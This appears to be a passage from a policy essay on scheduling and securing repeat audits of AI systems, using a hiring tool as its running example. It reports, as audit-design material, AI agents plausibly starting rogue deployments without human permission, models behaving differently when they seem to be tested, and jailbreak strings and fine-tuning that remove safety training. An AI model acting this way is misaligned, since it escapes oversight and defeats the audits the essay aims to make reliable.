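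Some conclusions also need to be split before the rule can apply, because they combine an adverse finding with a reassuring one. METR's pilot examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. The adverse finding, that agents could plausibly start these deployments, should stay open until someone shows that safeguards or other changes have removed the problem. METR expected the reassuring finding about robustness to weaken substantially within months.

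### The retailer's finding, rewritten

With these records and conditions, the auditor could replace the notice on the retailer's website with this:

> Between 2 and 6 March 2026, the retailer's screening tool met the city's five-point limit, under the rule in force on 2 March. In 2,000 pairs of CVs that differed only in first name, it shortlisted 50% of men and 48% of women, a gap of 2.0 points (95% interval: 0.6 to 3.4). The auditor ran test version 1 through the live application form. The CVs, the scoring rules, the tool's instructions and filters, and its cut-off score of 65 are on file with the full report. The retailer requested the model by an undated name, and the provider did not disclose which version was used. The auditor did not test recruiters' decisions or differences by age. This approval is suspended if the provider announces a different model under that name, or if the retailer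 edits the instructions or filters or moves the cut-off outside 60 to 70. The retailer checks the provider's changelog weekly and reports any such change within five working days. The approval lapses if any part of the 95% interval in a retest is at or above five points. Otherwise, it lapses on 31 August 2026 unless the auditor has renewed it.

When the provider points the name to a new model in June and announces the change, the approval is suspended, and the woman the tool rejects in July can see that nobody has tested the new model. If the provider doesn't announce the change, she may still read an approval that no longer describes the tool, but only until it lapses at the end of August.

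If the tool had failed in March, the second paragraph would be different:

> This finding describes the tool as it ran in March. It stays open until an independent auditor tests the current tool with new CVs and the whole 95% interval is below five points. The retailer must disclose every retest, including those that fail.

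## Deciding when to audit again

The retailer's rewritten approval lapses on 31 August, and a change to the model, the instructions or the filters suspends it sooner. An auditor who writes such terms has to choose the expiry date and the changes that trigger suspension. These choices depend mainly on how often the system changes and how long the auditor takes to report.

### How quickly evidence ages

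Suppose changes to a system arrive at random, on average r times a year. The probability that evidence of age a (in years) still describes the current system is then

P = exp(−ra)

To see why, divide the period into n short steps. Each step brings a change with a probability of about ra/n, so the chance that no step brings a change is (1 − ra/n)ⁿ. As the steps get shorter, this approaches exp(−ra).

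If a system changes six times a year and the auditor publishes the report ten weeks after testing, ra is 6 × 10/52, or 1.15, and the probability that the report describes the current version when it comes out is about 32%. Six months after publication, the probability is 2%. If the auditor had published two weeks after testing, the probability at publication would have been 79%.

| Changes per year | Evidence 2 weeks old | 10 weeks old | 36 weeks old |
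|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 79% | 32% | 2% |
| 2 | 93% | 68% | 25% |
| 1 | 96% | 83% | 50% |

The formula holds only if the average rate stays the same, changes arrive independently of one another and of the audit, and nobody reverses a change. Real releases often break these conditions. If the six changes came at equal intervals, one every 8.7 weeks, ten-week-old evidence would always be out of date. If they came in two bursts of three, with the bursts arriving at random, the probability that ten-week-old evidence is still current would be about 68%, because only the first change in a burst makes current evidence outdated. A company might also hold back an update until the auditor has finished testing, which would make an early change more likely than the formula implies.

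Most changes are probably not material, and r should count only those that are. If one change in six is material, the rate falls from six a year to one, and the bottom row of the table applies. But the auditor will rarely know that share in advance, since finding out whether a change was material usually takes a retest. P is also not the probability that the conclusion is true, because the retailer's tool may stay within the five-point limit under a new model, even though the version the auditor approved no longer exists.

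The formula can also help an auditor choose between auditing more often and reporting faster. Suppose an auditor tests once a year and takes ten weeks to report. If the system undergoes six material changes a year, the newest published report describes the current system only 5% of the time. Auditing twice a year raises that to 10%. Keeping the yearly audit but reporting within two weeks raises it to 13%, probably for less money. With one material change a year, the original schedule gives 52%, and adding a second audit helps slightly more than reporting faster (65% against 61%). The auditor of a fast-changing system should therefore shorten the time to publication before adding audits.

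### Different schedules for different parts

Brundage and colleagues propose assessing each part of a company as often as its rate of change requires. Auditors would review governance, safety culture, release procedures and security about once or twice a year. Incidents, training runs, releases and later adjustments to a model would each prompt a review of whether the company's controls worked and its risk decisions were sound. Software would continuously check what changes fastest, such as the deployed model's behaviour, its configuration and how people use it. A lead auditor would combine all this evidence.

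Audits on fixed dates don't depend on anyone reporting a change, and the company can budget for them, but it can also tidy up beforehand. Audits triggered by an event reach the new system sooner, but somebody has to tell the auditor about the event. Once automated checks are running, they don't need a report from the company, although they cover only what someone has written as a test.

For the retailer, that could mean a yearly review of how recruiters use the scores, a rerun of the CV test for each new model, and a daily software check of the model identifier, the instructions and the cut-off score.

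Continuous monitoring is the part of the proposal furthest from practice. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, an audit typically takes a few weeks, relies heavily on the company's own statements and produces conclusions with "a short half-life". At the second, auditors gather direct evidence over several months and check that the model they examine is the one the company has deployed. Extensive continuous monitoring starts at the third level, which Brundage and colleagues, writing in January 2026, expected to be possible in early 2027 at the earliest.

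Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks this autumn, and no auditor could complete a months-long audit for every release at that pace. A release should instead prompt a narrower review. The auditor would retest only the findings whose conditions have changed and leave the rest for the next full audit.

### Who reports a trigger, and how a company could evade it

A trigger needs a deadline and someone to report it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a 2026 law on the largest AI developers, sets deadlines for some of the events below. The Act does not set the deadlines marked "suggested", so an auditor would have to negotiate them.

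| Trigger | Who reports it | Deadline | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training run | Developer | Before it starts (suggested) | Call it an experiment, or split it into smaller runs |
| New or substantially modified model | Developer | By the day of release (Illinois) | Release it as a series of minor updates |
| Serious incident | Developer, though staff or the public may also report it | 72 hours (Illinois) | Investigate slowly, or call it a near miss |
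| Change to the company's safety rules | Developer | 30 days (Illinois) | Change the practice and leave the text alone |
| Provider replaces a model | Deployer | Five working days (suggested) | Stop reading the provider's changelog |
| Edit to instructions, filters or cut-off | Deployer | Five working days (suggested) | Reverse the edit before the auditor returns |
| Failed automated check | Auditor's software | Same day (suggested) | Serve the auditor's account a different version |

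Retesting after each material change works much less well when the company leaves some changes unreported. Suppose every material change prompts a retest and the auditor reports within two weeks. At six such changes a year, the newest report describes the current system 79% of the time, against 13% for a yearly audit with equally fast reporting. If the company reports only a random half of its changes, the figure falls to 40%. The harm would be greater if the company concealed the changes most likely to fail a retest.

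Splitting a large change into small updates is the easiest evasion to defend, because each update may really be small. The Illinois act prevents one version of this. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and counts later fine-tuning and other material modifications toward that total, so a developer can't stay below the limit by training in stages. But the act leaves each developer to explain in its own safety framework how it decides when a model is "substantially modified". A developer could choose a high threshold, or compare each update only with the previous week's model.

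An auditor can prevent this by comparing each update with the last audited version, as the retailer has to do with its five-point limit. If no single number measures the change, the contract could require a retest after, say, ten updates or three months after the first of them, whichever comes sooner. A company that split one large change into ten updates would then still trigger a retest.

The incident deadline has a different weakness. The 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred, so a slow investigation postpones the deadline. (If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.) The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, counts under the clause on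 unauthorised access only if it results in death or bodily injury, but an auditor would want to know about the theft long before then.

In Illinois, incident reports go to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, and the public can't obtain them through freedom-of-information requests. So an audit contract should require the company to send the auditor a copy of each report when it files it. The contract should also state that if the company conceals a change, its approval ends as of the date of the change, no matter when the auditor finds out. Otherwise the company can keep its approval for a few more months by hiding the change.

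To find concealed changes, Brundage and colleagues suggest sampling logs at random, comparing public with private documents and protecting employees who report problems. If a company refuses access without good reason, auditors should infer that the withheld information is unfavorable. These methods all require deep access, so an auditor who can use only the public product will depend more on fixed dates and repeated tests.

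### What the law requires

Most of the legal rules schedule audits by the calendar. Illinois's governor signed the state's AI safety act on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after California's and New York's, and the first to require a yearly independent audit. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

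The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's section on safety frameworks, which includes following its own framework. Because these findings are about a process, a yearly interval is more reasonable than it would be for a test of one model's behaviour.

The timing is looser than "yearly" suggests. The Illinois act requires a developer to "annually retain" an auditor but sets no date for finishing the work. If "annually" means once in each calendar year, which the act doesn't say, a developer could hire one auditor in January 2028 and the next in December 2029, almost two years apart. After receiving the report, the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. If a system changes six times a year and the auditor has already taken ten weeks, waiting the full 30 days would lower the chance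 that a test result still describes the system from 32% to 19%.

The act also requires the report to include items such as the method and the lead auditor's signature, but it doesn't require the dates of the evidence or the model versions examined. Auditors should include them anyway.

Illinois doesn't require a new audit for a new model. The developer has to publish its own transparency report, which summarizes its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, if they did at all. It must also send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that it chooses. There can't be evidence on compliance before 2028. Only the attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, including a failure to have the audit done, and $3 million for later ones. Brundage and colleagues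 expect one audit at their second level to cost about $1 million.

New York City's Local Law 144 sets a firmer limit for hiring tools. The city's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* bars employers from using a tool more than a year after its last bias audit. The year runs from the audit, but the auditor may have used older historical data. At a rate of just one material change a year, year-old evidence has a 37% chance of describing the current tool. Employers must also publish the tool's distribution date, but a provider can replace the model inside the tool without changing that date or obliging the employer to commission a new audit.

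There is evidence that compliance in New York is poor. The state comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing badly handled complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers and vendors, the city's department found one case of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, and the comptroller's staff found 17 that it had missed.

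Those are possible breaches, and one company may account for several, so fewer than half the companies may have broken the law. Still, the figures show that a deadline achieves little when nobody competent checks whether employers meet it. The department had particular trouble with employers that had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit. An inspector can tell from an audit's date that it has expired, but only if the employer has posted it.

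The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. They must also reassess their risks before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks, but the launch doesn't trigger an early audit. They must publish the auditor's report within three months of receiving it.

Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, a provider will have to repeat the conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the law, after a "substantial modification". This means a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Of these rules, only this one requires a complete new assessment when the system itself changes. But for most high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so the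 requirement would not lead to an independent audit of the retailer's tool.

| Rule | Fixed interval | What a major change requires |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | Yearly outside audit from 2028 | The developer's own report |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Audit no more than a year old | Nothing until the year is up |
| EU Digital Services Act | Outside audit at least yearly | The platform's own risk assessment, for critical features |
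| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | None for self-assessed systems | A new assessment, usually by the provider |

An auditor can't rely on any of these rules to keep a finding current, so the audit contract has to add what they lack. In Illinois or New York, it has to require a retest after material changes. Under the AI Act, it has to require an outside assessor and set a date by which an assessment must happen, even if the provider never declares a substantial modification.

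### Laws about who may audit

New laws in California and Virginia deal with AI auditors first and leave the timetable for audits until later. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* summarises them. Under California's SB 813, a state agency is to bring together working groups to set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, the outside bodies that would check AI developers. California's AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Under Virginia's HB 797, a legislative commission is to study the licensing of such auditors and recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

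The Coalition is an advocacy group whose experts testified for the California bills and helped word the Illinois one, so it isn't a neutral judge of their importance. Its summary mentions no audit interval for California or Virginia. The working groups could still set one, since an auditing standard can include how soon to repeat the audit.

The California register may also make approved auditors easier to find, which would help a company that needs a retest within weeks. But if the law defines "AI audit" broadly, a university group that notices a change in a public product might have to register before publishing an audit of it. Such groups are often free to test a new release on the day it appears, and a slow registration process would take away that advantage.

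### The White House accord

Six companies have agreed to a deadline for hiring an auditor, but not for the audit itself. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised internal controls, an "independent external auditor" to assess whether they work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the administration announced no way to enforce it.

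The dates came on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

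A company can therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The auditor may also arrive a month before the company has settled the standards to audit against. If the board committee meets in January, it will probably have little or nothing from the external auditor to read.

The auditor's task has also become less clear. In September, the auditor was to assess whether the controls work. Under the December statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", and an auditor who only monitors a model may never issue a conclusion.

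The accord allows its steps to be made law later. Until then, the auditors' best opportunity is the contract they sign this month. They could use it to set the last day of testing and the deadline for the report, and to list the changes that would require another audit.

### What frequent audits cost

*Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023) calls for auditing AI services in use as well as during development, but adds that the need for each audit has to be balanced against its cost. One way it describes to do this is to match the depth of an audit to the risk.

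Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at their lowest level costs $300,000 to $600,000, with "very high uncertainty". Six a year would cost $1.8 million to $3.6 million. Even the higher figure is less than 1% of revenue for a developer large enough to fall under the Illinois act, so cost is a weak argument against auditing the largest companies frequently. A better argument is the shortage of qualified people. Auditors who spend the year repeating shallow checks at one company aren't available for a deeper audit there or a first audit elsewhere, and the company's own safety staff have to stop work to answer their questions.

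The retailer doesn't need to spend $300,000 every time the model changes, which would be hard to justify. Most of that money goes to designing the CV test and agreeing on the criteria. Rerunning the test takes 4,000 calls to the tool and some of the auditor's time.

Each further increase in audit frequency also helps less. Suppose that once every two years a change like the June switch keeps five women a day off the shortlist, and that only the routine audit can detect it. With yearly audits, the fault lasts six months on average and affects about 625 women. Quarterly audits reduce this to about 156, which is 78 fewer women for each extra audit. Monthly audits reduce it to about 52, but each extra audit now spares only six or seven. There is a strong case for moving from yearly to quarterly audits, but whether to go monthly depends on how much the retest costs.

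The same reasoning gives a rough rule for the interval. If an audit costs C, harmful changes arrive h times a year, and each does harm worth L per year until someone finds it, then auditing every T years costs about

C/T + hLT/2

per year, as long as harmful changes are rare compared with audits. The total is lowest when T = √(2C/(hL)). If harmful changes become four times as common, the retailer should audit twice as often, and the same is true if automation cuts the price of an audit to a quarter. The weak point is L, because someone has to put a price on a lost place on the shortlist, and the retailer and the rejected applicants won't agree on it.

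Repeating a bad test does not improve it. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. Some of the budget for repeat audits is better spent on checking the test.

Triggers reduce the need for routine audits. If the retailer reports the June switch promptly, the auditor can rerun the CV test that month, and one or two routine audits a year may be enough for everything else.

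## Securing the data and access that repeated audits need

When the provider switches models in June, the auditor can rerun the CV test only if the retailer's application form still accepts test CVs. To explain a different result, the auditor also needs to know which model the system used in March and which it uses in June. The contract should guarantee this access and information before the first audit, because the retailer has less reason to agree after a bad result.

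### The least access each claim needs

Deeper access takes more of both sides' time and increases the company's risk of leaks. An auditor should therefore start from the claim and ask for the least access that can support it.

| Claim | Least access that can support it | In the retailer's case |
|---|---|---|
| The system people use behaves in a certain way | Queries to the live system | CV pairs sent through the application form |
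| The system has not changed since the test | Version records and change logs | The model version behind each score, and every edit to the instructions, filters and cut-off |
| The system affects people in a certain way | Samples of real use, with outcomes | Applications, scores and recruiters' decisions |
| The model has or lacks an internal property, such as a hidden capability | Weights and training records | Held by the provider |
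| The organisation controls the system as it claims to | Documents and interviews | Who approves a new cut-off, and what happened the last time |

The March audit used only queries, so it could support a claim about how the tool treats matched CVs, but not about how many real women got interviews. Real applicants differ in more than their names, and recruiters may overrule the score. Counting those interviews requires usage records that include applicants' sex and whether they were interviewed. Cen and Alur point out that New York's rules don't let an auditor infer an applicant's sex or race, so that part of the analysis excludes applicants who did not state theirs.

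The retailer can't hand over weights or training records that it doesn't have. If a claim depends on them, the auditor has to make the provider a party to the contract or drop the claim.

### How far queries can go

Auditors with "black-box" access can only give a system inputs and see its outputs, while those with "white-box" access can also examine and alter the model's weights. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) add "outside-the-box" access to information about how the company built and deployed the system, such as its code, training data and internal test results. They argue that auditors with only black-box access will miss too much.

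Querying a model can reveal failures but can't rule them out. If a model gives no harmful answer to 3,000 randomly chosen prompts, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 prompts of that kind would produce one. But all 3,000 could miss a failure that only an odd string of characters triggers. An auditor with access to the weights can search for such strings by using the model's gradients to find changes to a prompt that make a harmful answer more likely. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using this method on open models and then trying the resulting strings on the closed ones.

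An auditor who can fine-tune a model can find abilities that its refusals normally hide. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a model's safety training. An auditor who sees only outputs can't tell which component produced them. If the retailer's scores shifted in June, for example, the provider might have changed the model or only put a new filter in front of it.

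White-box access to a model's weights gives an auditor more ways to look for a hidden capability, but failing to find one is still weak evidence that none exists. Casper and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that tools for interpreting a model's internals were imperfect and that nobody had solved how to analyze large models thoroughly.

Cen and Alur recommend black-box access as the minimum and consider full access to a company's development process often unnecessary. They seem to take the opposite side, but they are mostly comparing queries with other partial views, such as the training data, the training procedure, or the model's design without its weights. Each of these could lead to many different models, so none of them can establish how the finished one behaves, and only tests of the finished model give evidence about the system people use.

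They also agree that queries can't show what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's own data scientists did not find until 2019 that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an auditor who had seen the formula might have made the company justify it earlier.

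Queries are especially useful in repeated audits. Auditors can rerun the CV test after the provider rebuilds its model, as long as the system still takes in CVs and returns scores, whereas tools that examine weights may need adapting to each new design. It makes sense to run queries after every material change and use deeper access less often, for claims that queries can't support.

Cen and Alur go too far when they write that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice. Transluce found that models adapt to whoever seems to be asking, and a company could treat the auditor's account differently, so an audit's results may not match what other users get. Cen and Alur themselves list protection against manipulation as a problem for future work.

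### Who has to supply the evidence

How much evidence a company hands over depends partly on what the auditor assumes without it. Cen and Alur make this precise by treating an audit as a hypothesis test. For the retailer, let

g = (men's shortlisting rate − women's shortlisting rate) − 5 points

so that the tool complies if g ≤ 0. An auditor who presumes compliance starts from g ≤ 0 and fails the tool only if the data contradict that. An auditor who presumes non-compliance starts from g > 0 and approves the tool only if the data contradict that.

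Suppose 50 men and 50 equally qualified women apply each working day, and the tool shortlists 50% of the men and 40% of the women. One week's records show a gap of 10 points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 19. That interval includes the 5-point limit, so an auditor who presumes compliance can't fail the tool. A year's records narrow the interval to about 9 to 11, which is entirely above the limit, so the tool fails. If the auditor presumes compliance, the retailer therefore does best by handing over only one week of records.

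The opposite presumption reverses the incentive, so a retailer with a fair tool wants the auditor to see more data. If the true gap is 2 points, one week's records are too few for the tool to pass, but a year's records give an interval of about 1 to 3 points, and it passes. New York's law requires "statistically significant" audits without specifying which presumption applies, so, as Cen and Alur observe, it may reward employers for releasing as little data as possible.

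Auditors should presume non-compliance when a company wants approval. The retailer's rewritten approval already does this in a retest, because it requires the whole interval to stay below five points. Each repeat audit also needs fresh records, since reusing data across audits invalidates the statistical guarantees.

### What a returning auditor needs

A one-off auditor has to get in once. For an auditor who will come back, the contract should secure five more things.

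The system should name the version that produced each response so that auditors can explain differences in results. Facchini lacked such a record and so could not explain the shift in GPT-4.1's bias. The retailer should store the version with every score, along with the instructions, filters and cut-off used at the time. The provider supplies the version label, which could be wrong. As a check, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors build statistical "signatures" of the models they audit and compare them with those of the deployed models.

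Some documentation will exist even without an audit. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models must update their documentation after material changes and keep it for at least ten years from a model's release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They must give the EU's AI Office the latest version on request, so an auditor who wants to track changes should save each version as it appears.

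With advance notice, an auditor can run the old model beside the new one before the provider withdraws it. If the test already exists, even two weeks' notice may be enough. The retailer can promise notice of its own edits, but to promise notice of model switches, it needs the provider to promise the same.

Retained copies of a system let auditors check earlier findings after the system changes or is withdrawn. Within nine months, findings on three of the four models in Facchini's first wave could no longer be checked. The copy has to include the instructions, filters and software settings, because the weights alone won't reproduce the system. With the old and new versions available, the auditor can run the same test on both on the same day, so that any difference in results comes from the system and not from a revised test. Casper and colleagues add that having both the old and new weights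 helps auditors judge whether a developer's fix worked.

The company could store a copy of an old model offline instead of keeping it on public servers, and restore it when the auditor asks, for as long as any open finding or current approval depends on it. This is still a burden, particularly if the old model was dangerous, and the company may have to secure it as carefully as the current one.

Standing credentials, which remain valid between audits, prevent the company from delaying a retest by renegotiating access. If a system changes at random, six times a year on average, and the auditor needs four weeks to get access after a release, there is a 37% chance that the system will have changed again before testing starts.

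Finally, the auditor needs some accounts that the company can't recognise as the auditor's, so that it can't serve the auditor a more careful version of the model than everyone else gets. The contract should permit these accounts, since they may otherwise break the company's terms of use. The auditor should send the same test through known and unknown accounts and compare the results. The prompts also have to look like ordinary use, because the model might otherwise recognise a test from its wording, whichever account sends it.

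### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for frontier AI companies, those with the most capable models. Each higher level adds to the access required by the level below it and requires readers to trust the company less.

| Level | Typical access to systems | Typical access to the company | What auditors could still miss | Feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
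|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions, with reasoning and output probabilities; safety filters switched on or off | Organisation chart, written statements, key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Now |
| 2, moderate | Partial view of model internals; samples of training logs; all safeguards removable | Safety cases, decision records, past incidents, interviews across departments | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
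| 3, high | Weights of all models, training data, continuous monitoring | Any process or decision, all relevant staff, internal messages about safety | Compromised monitoring; collusion among several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Tamper-evident logs and checks on the hardware itself | Several independent teams, inspections at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Possibly late 2027 |

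They recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and would like the leading companies to reach the second soon. They set the dates for the top two levels on the assumption that significant investment would begin soon. Audits at those levels could cost several million dollars a year.

The levels are useful mainly because they make auditors state what they could not have detected. At level 1, an auditor might report finding no evidence in three weeks of queries that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A reader who knows the level also knows that a developer determined to hide that ability could probably have done so.

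An access level is only a summary, and papers label the same access differently. Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as black-box access. However, it includes output probabilities, which Casper and colleagues class as "grey-box" access, meaning a limited view of the model's inner workings. The contract and the audit report should therefore list the access item by item.

### People and documents

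Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors "need access to people, primarily". He thinks debates about access focus on the wrong thing, and said that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none.

Employees may remember relevant facts that an organization's records leave out. Suppose a retailer's policy requires two managers to approve a new cut-off score, and the file for May contains both signatures. The employee who made the change may remember that the second manager was on holiday and signed a week later. An auditor could search every document with a language model and still not find this, because nobody wrote it down.

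Interviews have weaknesses that matter more when audits repeat. People forget, some will give the answer their employer prefers, and the employee who explained the May change may be gone by the following March. The auditor should use interviews to find out which records matter, check what people said against those records, and write down the findings for the next auditor.

Chiodo also wants the audit team to mirror the development team, arguing that auditors can't assess a role that none of them understands. That would be expensive for a large developer, but for the retailer it might mean adding one person who has worked as a recruiter.

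### What companies stand to lose

Companies have good reasons to limit access to their models. They cannot recall stolen weights, and a thief can run the model with its safeguards removed. Repeated audits add to the risk because they need retained copies and standing credentials, each of which gives an attacker another way in.

Audits could also expose trade secrets. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property behind a commercial model, and an auditor who works for several developers could carry ideas from one to another. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be a greater risk, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. That is probably true, but auditors still add to the risk.

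Sharing data with an auditor can compromise the privacy of people who never agreed to take part in the audit. The retailer's applicants sent their CVs to get a job, and a usage sample could reveal their health or family circumstances to a stranger. The auditor can often work with less data. To calculate shortlisting rates, for example, the auditor needs only each applicant's sex, score and outcome, and the retailer can replace the names with codes.

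Staff time is the hardest of these burdens to avoid. Engineers have to restore old versions of the system and prepare test environments, and the people an auditor most wants to interview are often the busiest.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which gives the view of a group of leading developers, supports outside assessment "where appropriate" as a complement to internal work. It says that assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary" and show beforehand that they can protect it, and that training data and weights should stay protected. It acknowledges that replicating a developer's test may require a near-identical version of the model and complete documentation, and that this is often difficult to achieve. It also accepts that a version with limited safety training may help assessors find underlying capabilities.

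The minimum-information principle is close to the one behind the table of claims, so the disagreement is about who decides what information is necessary. A developer who decides can rule out a finding by withholding the evidence for it, but letting the auditor decide alone leaves the developer with no protection against careless requests. Casper et al. and Brundage et al. both want a procedure for settling such disputes. An audit contract could name an arbitrator and require a ruling within five working days, since a slow ruling would let the developer delay the audit.

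### Rooms, enclaves and proofs

Several methods let an auditor examine sensitive material without taking it away. The simplest is a room at the company's offices, where the auditor works on a company machine under a confidentiality agreement. Similar practices are well established in other fields. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to nuclear sites, and companies planning a merger use "clean rooms" to examine each other's confidential records.

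A secure room on the company's premises protects the model weights well and lets the auditor explore the model freely. It suits a yearly deep review better than a retest after every release, because someone has to travel there and the company may see which tests the auditor runs.

Remote access is quicker to repeat. The auditor sends a program to the company's servers, where it runs on the real model, and gets back only the results. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which the auditor first develops the test on a mock model and data. They warn that some results, such as the products of weights and internal activations, could let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so the company needs a way to object to particular requests.

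A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. It lets an auditor test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the questions to the developer, who could otherwise train the next model on them. The developer loads the encrypted model and the auditor loads the encrypted test. The hardware certifies which program is running, runs the test inside the enclave and releases only the agreed result.

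Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with PySyft, a framework from the nonprofit OpenMined, on Nvidia H100 chips. According to Brundage and colleagues, these trials had covered only small systems not in production. The trials show that both sides can keep their secrets during a test, but not that the method works for a full audit of a frontier model, where the auditor may want to change the test after seeing the first results.

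Cryptographic proofs could give auditors more assurance. In the simplest version, a company computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file that holds the weights, and gives it to the auditor. If the company restores the file a year later and the fingerprint matches, the auditor knows it is the same file. This check takes almost no effort and makes retained copies much more trustworthy.

But a hash can't prove that the company served customers from that file. The company would need to prove that a particular answer came from the model with that hash, without revealing the weights. Brundage and colleagues include related tools, such as "proof of training" and tamper-evident logs, in their top two levels, which they judged not yet feasible. An auditor signing a contract now should ask for hashes and a secure room, and use enclaves only as a pilot.

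### Access terms in standards and law

According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. Brundage and colleagues cite it for the principle that an access agreement should specify what auditors may do with the information they receive. They also cite its rules that payment must not depend on the results and that evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest. These terms are a reasonable starting point for a contract, but a reader could not tell from a statement that an audit "followed AEF-1" which model versions or records the auditor saw.

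An act of the Illinois General Assembly will require large developers to give their yearly auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever they publish under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises, and may restrict taking notes and copying, keeping or removing documents.

"Reasonably necessary" means necessary for auditing whether the developer follows the act's section on safety frameworks. A developer could argue that such an audit requires documents and interviews but not weights. The auditor could answer that confirming the results of a capability test requires running the model. The section on audits does not specify who settles such a dispute.

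The limits on notes are a bigger problem for repeated audits than for a single one, because the 2029 auditor can't compare the two years in detail if the 2028 auditor wasn't allowed to keep notes. The developer must keep the unredacted report while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, but the section doesn't require it to keep copies of the audited models. The auditor could seal the working papers and leave them with the developer, which would have to produce them unopened at the next audit.

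State officials may see less than the auditor. DLA Piper (2026) notes that neither the emergency management agency nor any other state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. But the act exempts any unredacted report that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to have some.

Draft EU rules would let the European Commission examine model weights and hosting infrastructure, and give it every level of access that a provider's own employees have, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), which welcomed them in April. Access equal to that of employees is a better standard than "reasonably necessary" access, because the auditor can check it against the company's access records. But the draft concerns the Commission's powers, so a private auditor would have to negotiate the same term.

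### When the company refuses

When a company refuses a request for data or access, the audit report should record the refusal next to the finding it affects. The auditor should state what they asked for and when, what the company offered instead, what reason it gave, and which conclusion they couldn't reach as a result. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), proposes that evaluators disclose enough for readers to judge the quality and limits of an evaluation. Readers can't do that without knowing what the company withheld.

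It is less clear what readers should conclude from a refusal. Brundage and colleagues want an unjustified refusal to count against the company, which they call an adverse inference. They cite the auditing standard ISA 705 as a precedent, but it is a weaker one than they suggest. Under ISA 705, an auditor who can't get enough evidence qualifies the opinion or declines to give one. An adverse opinion requires evidence that the accounts are wrong.

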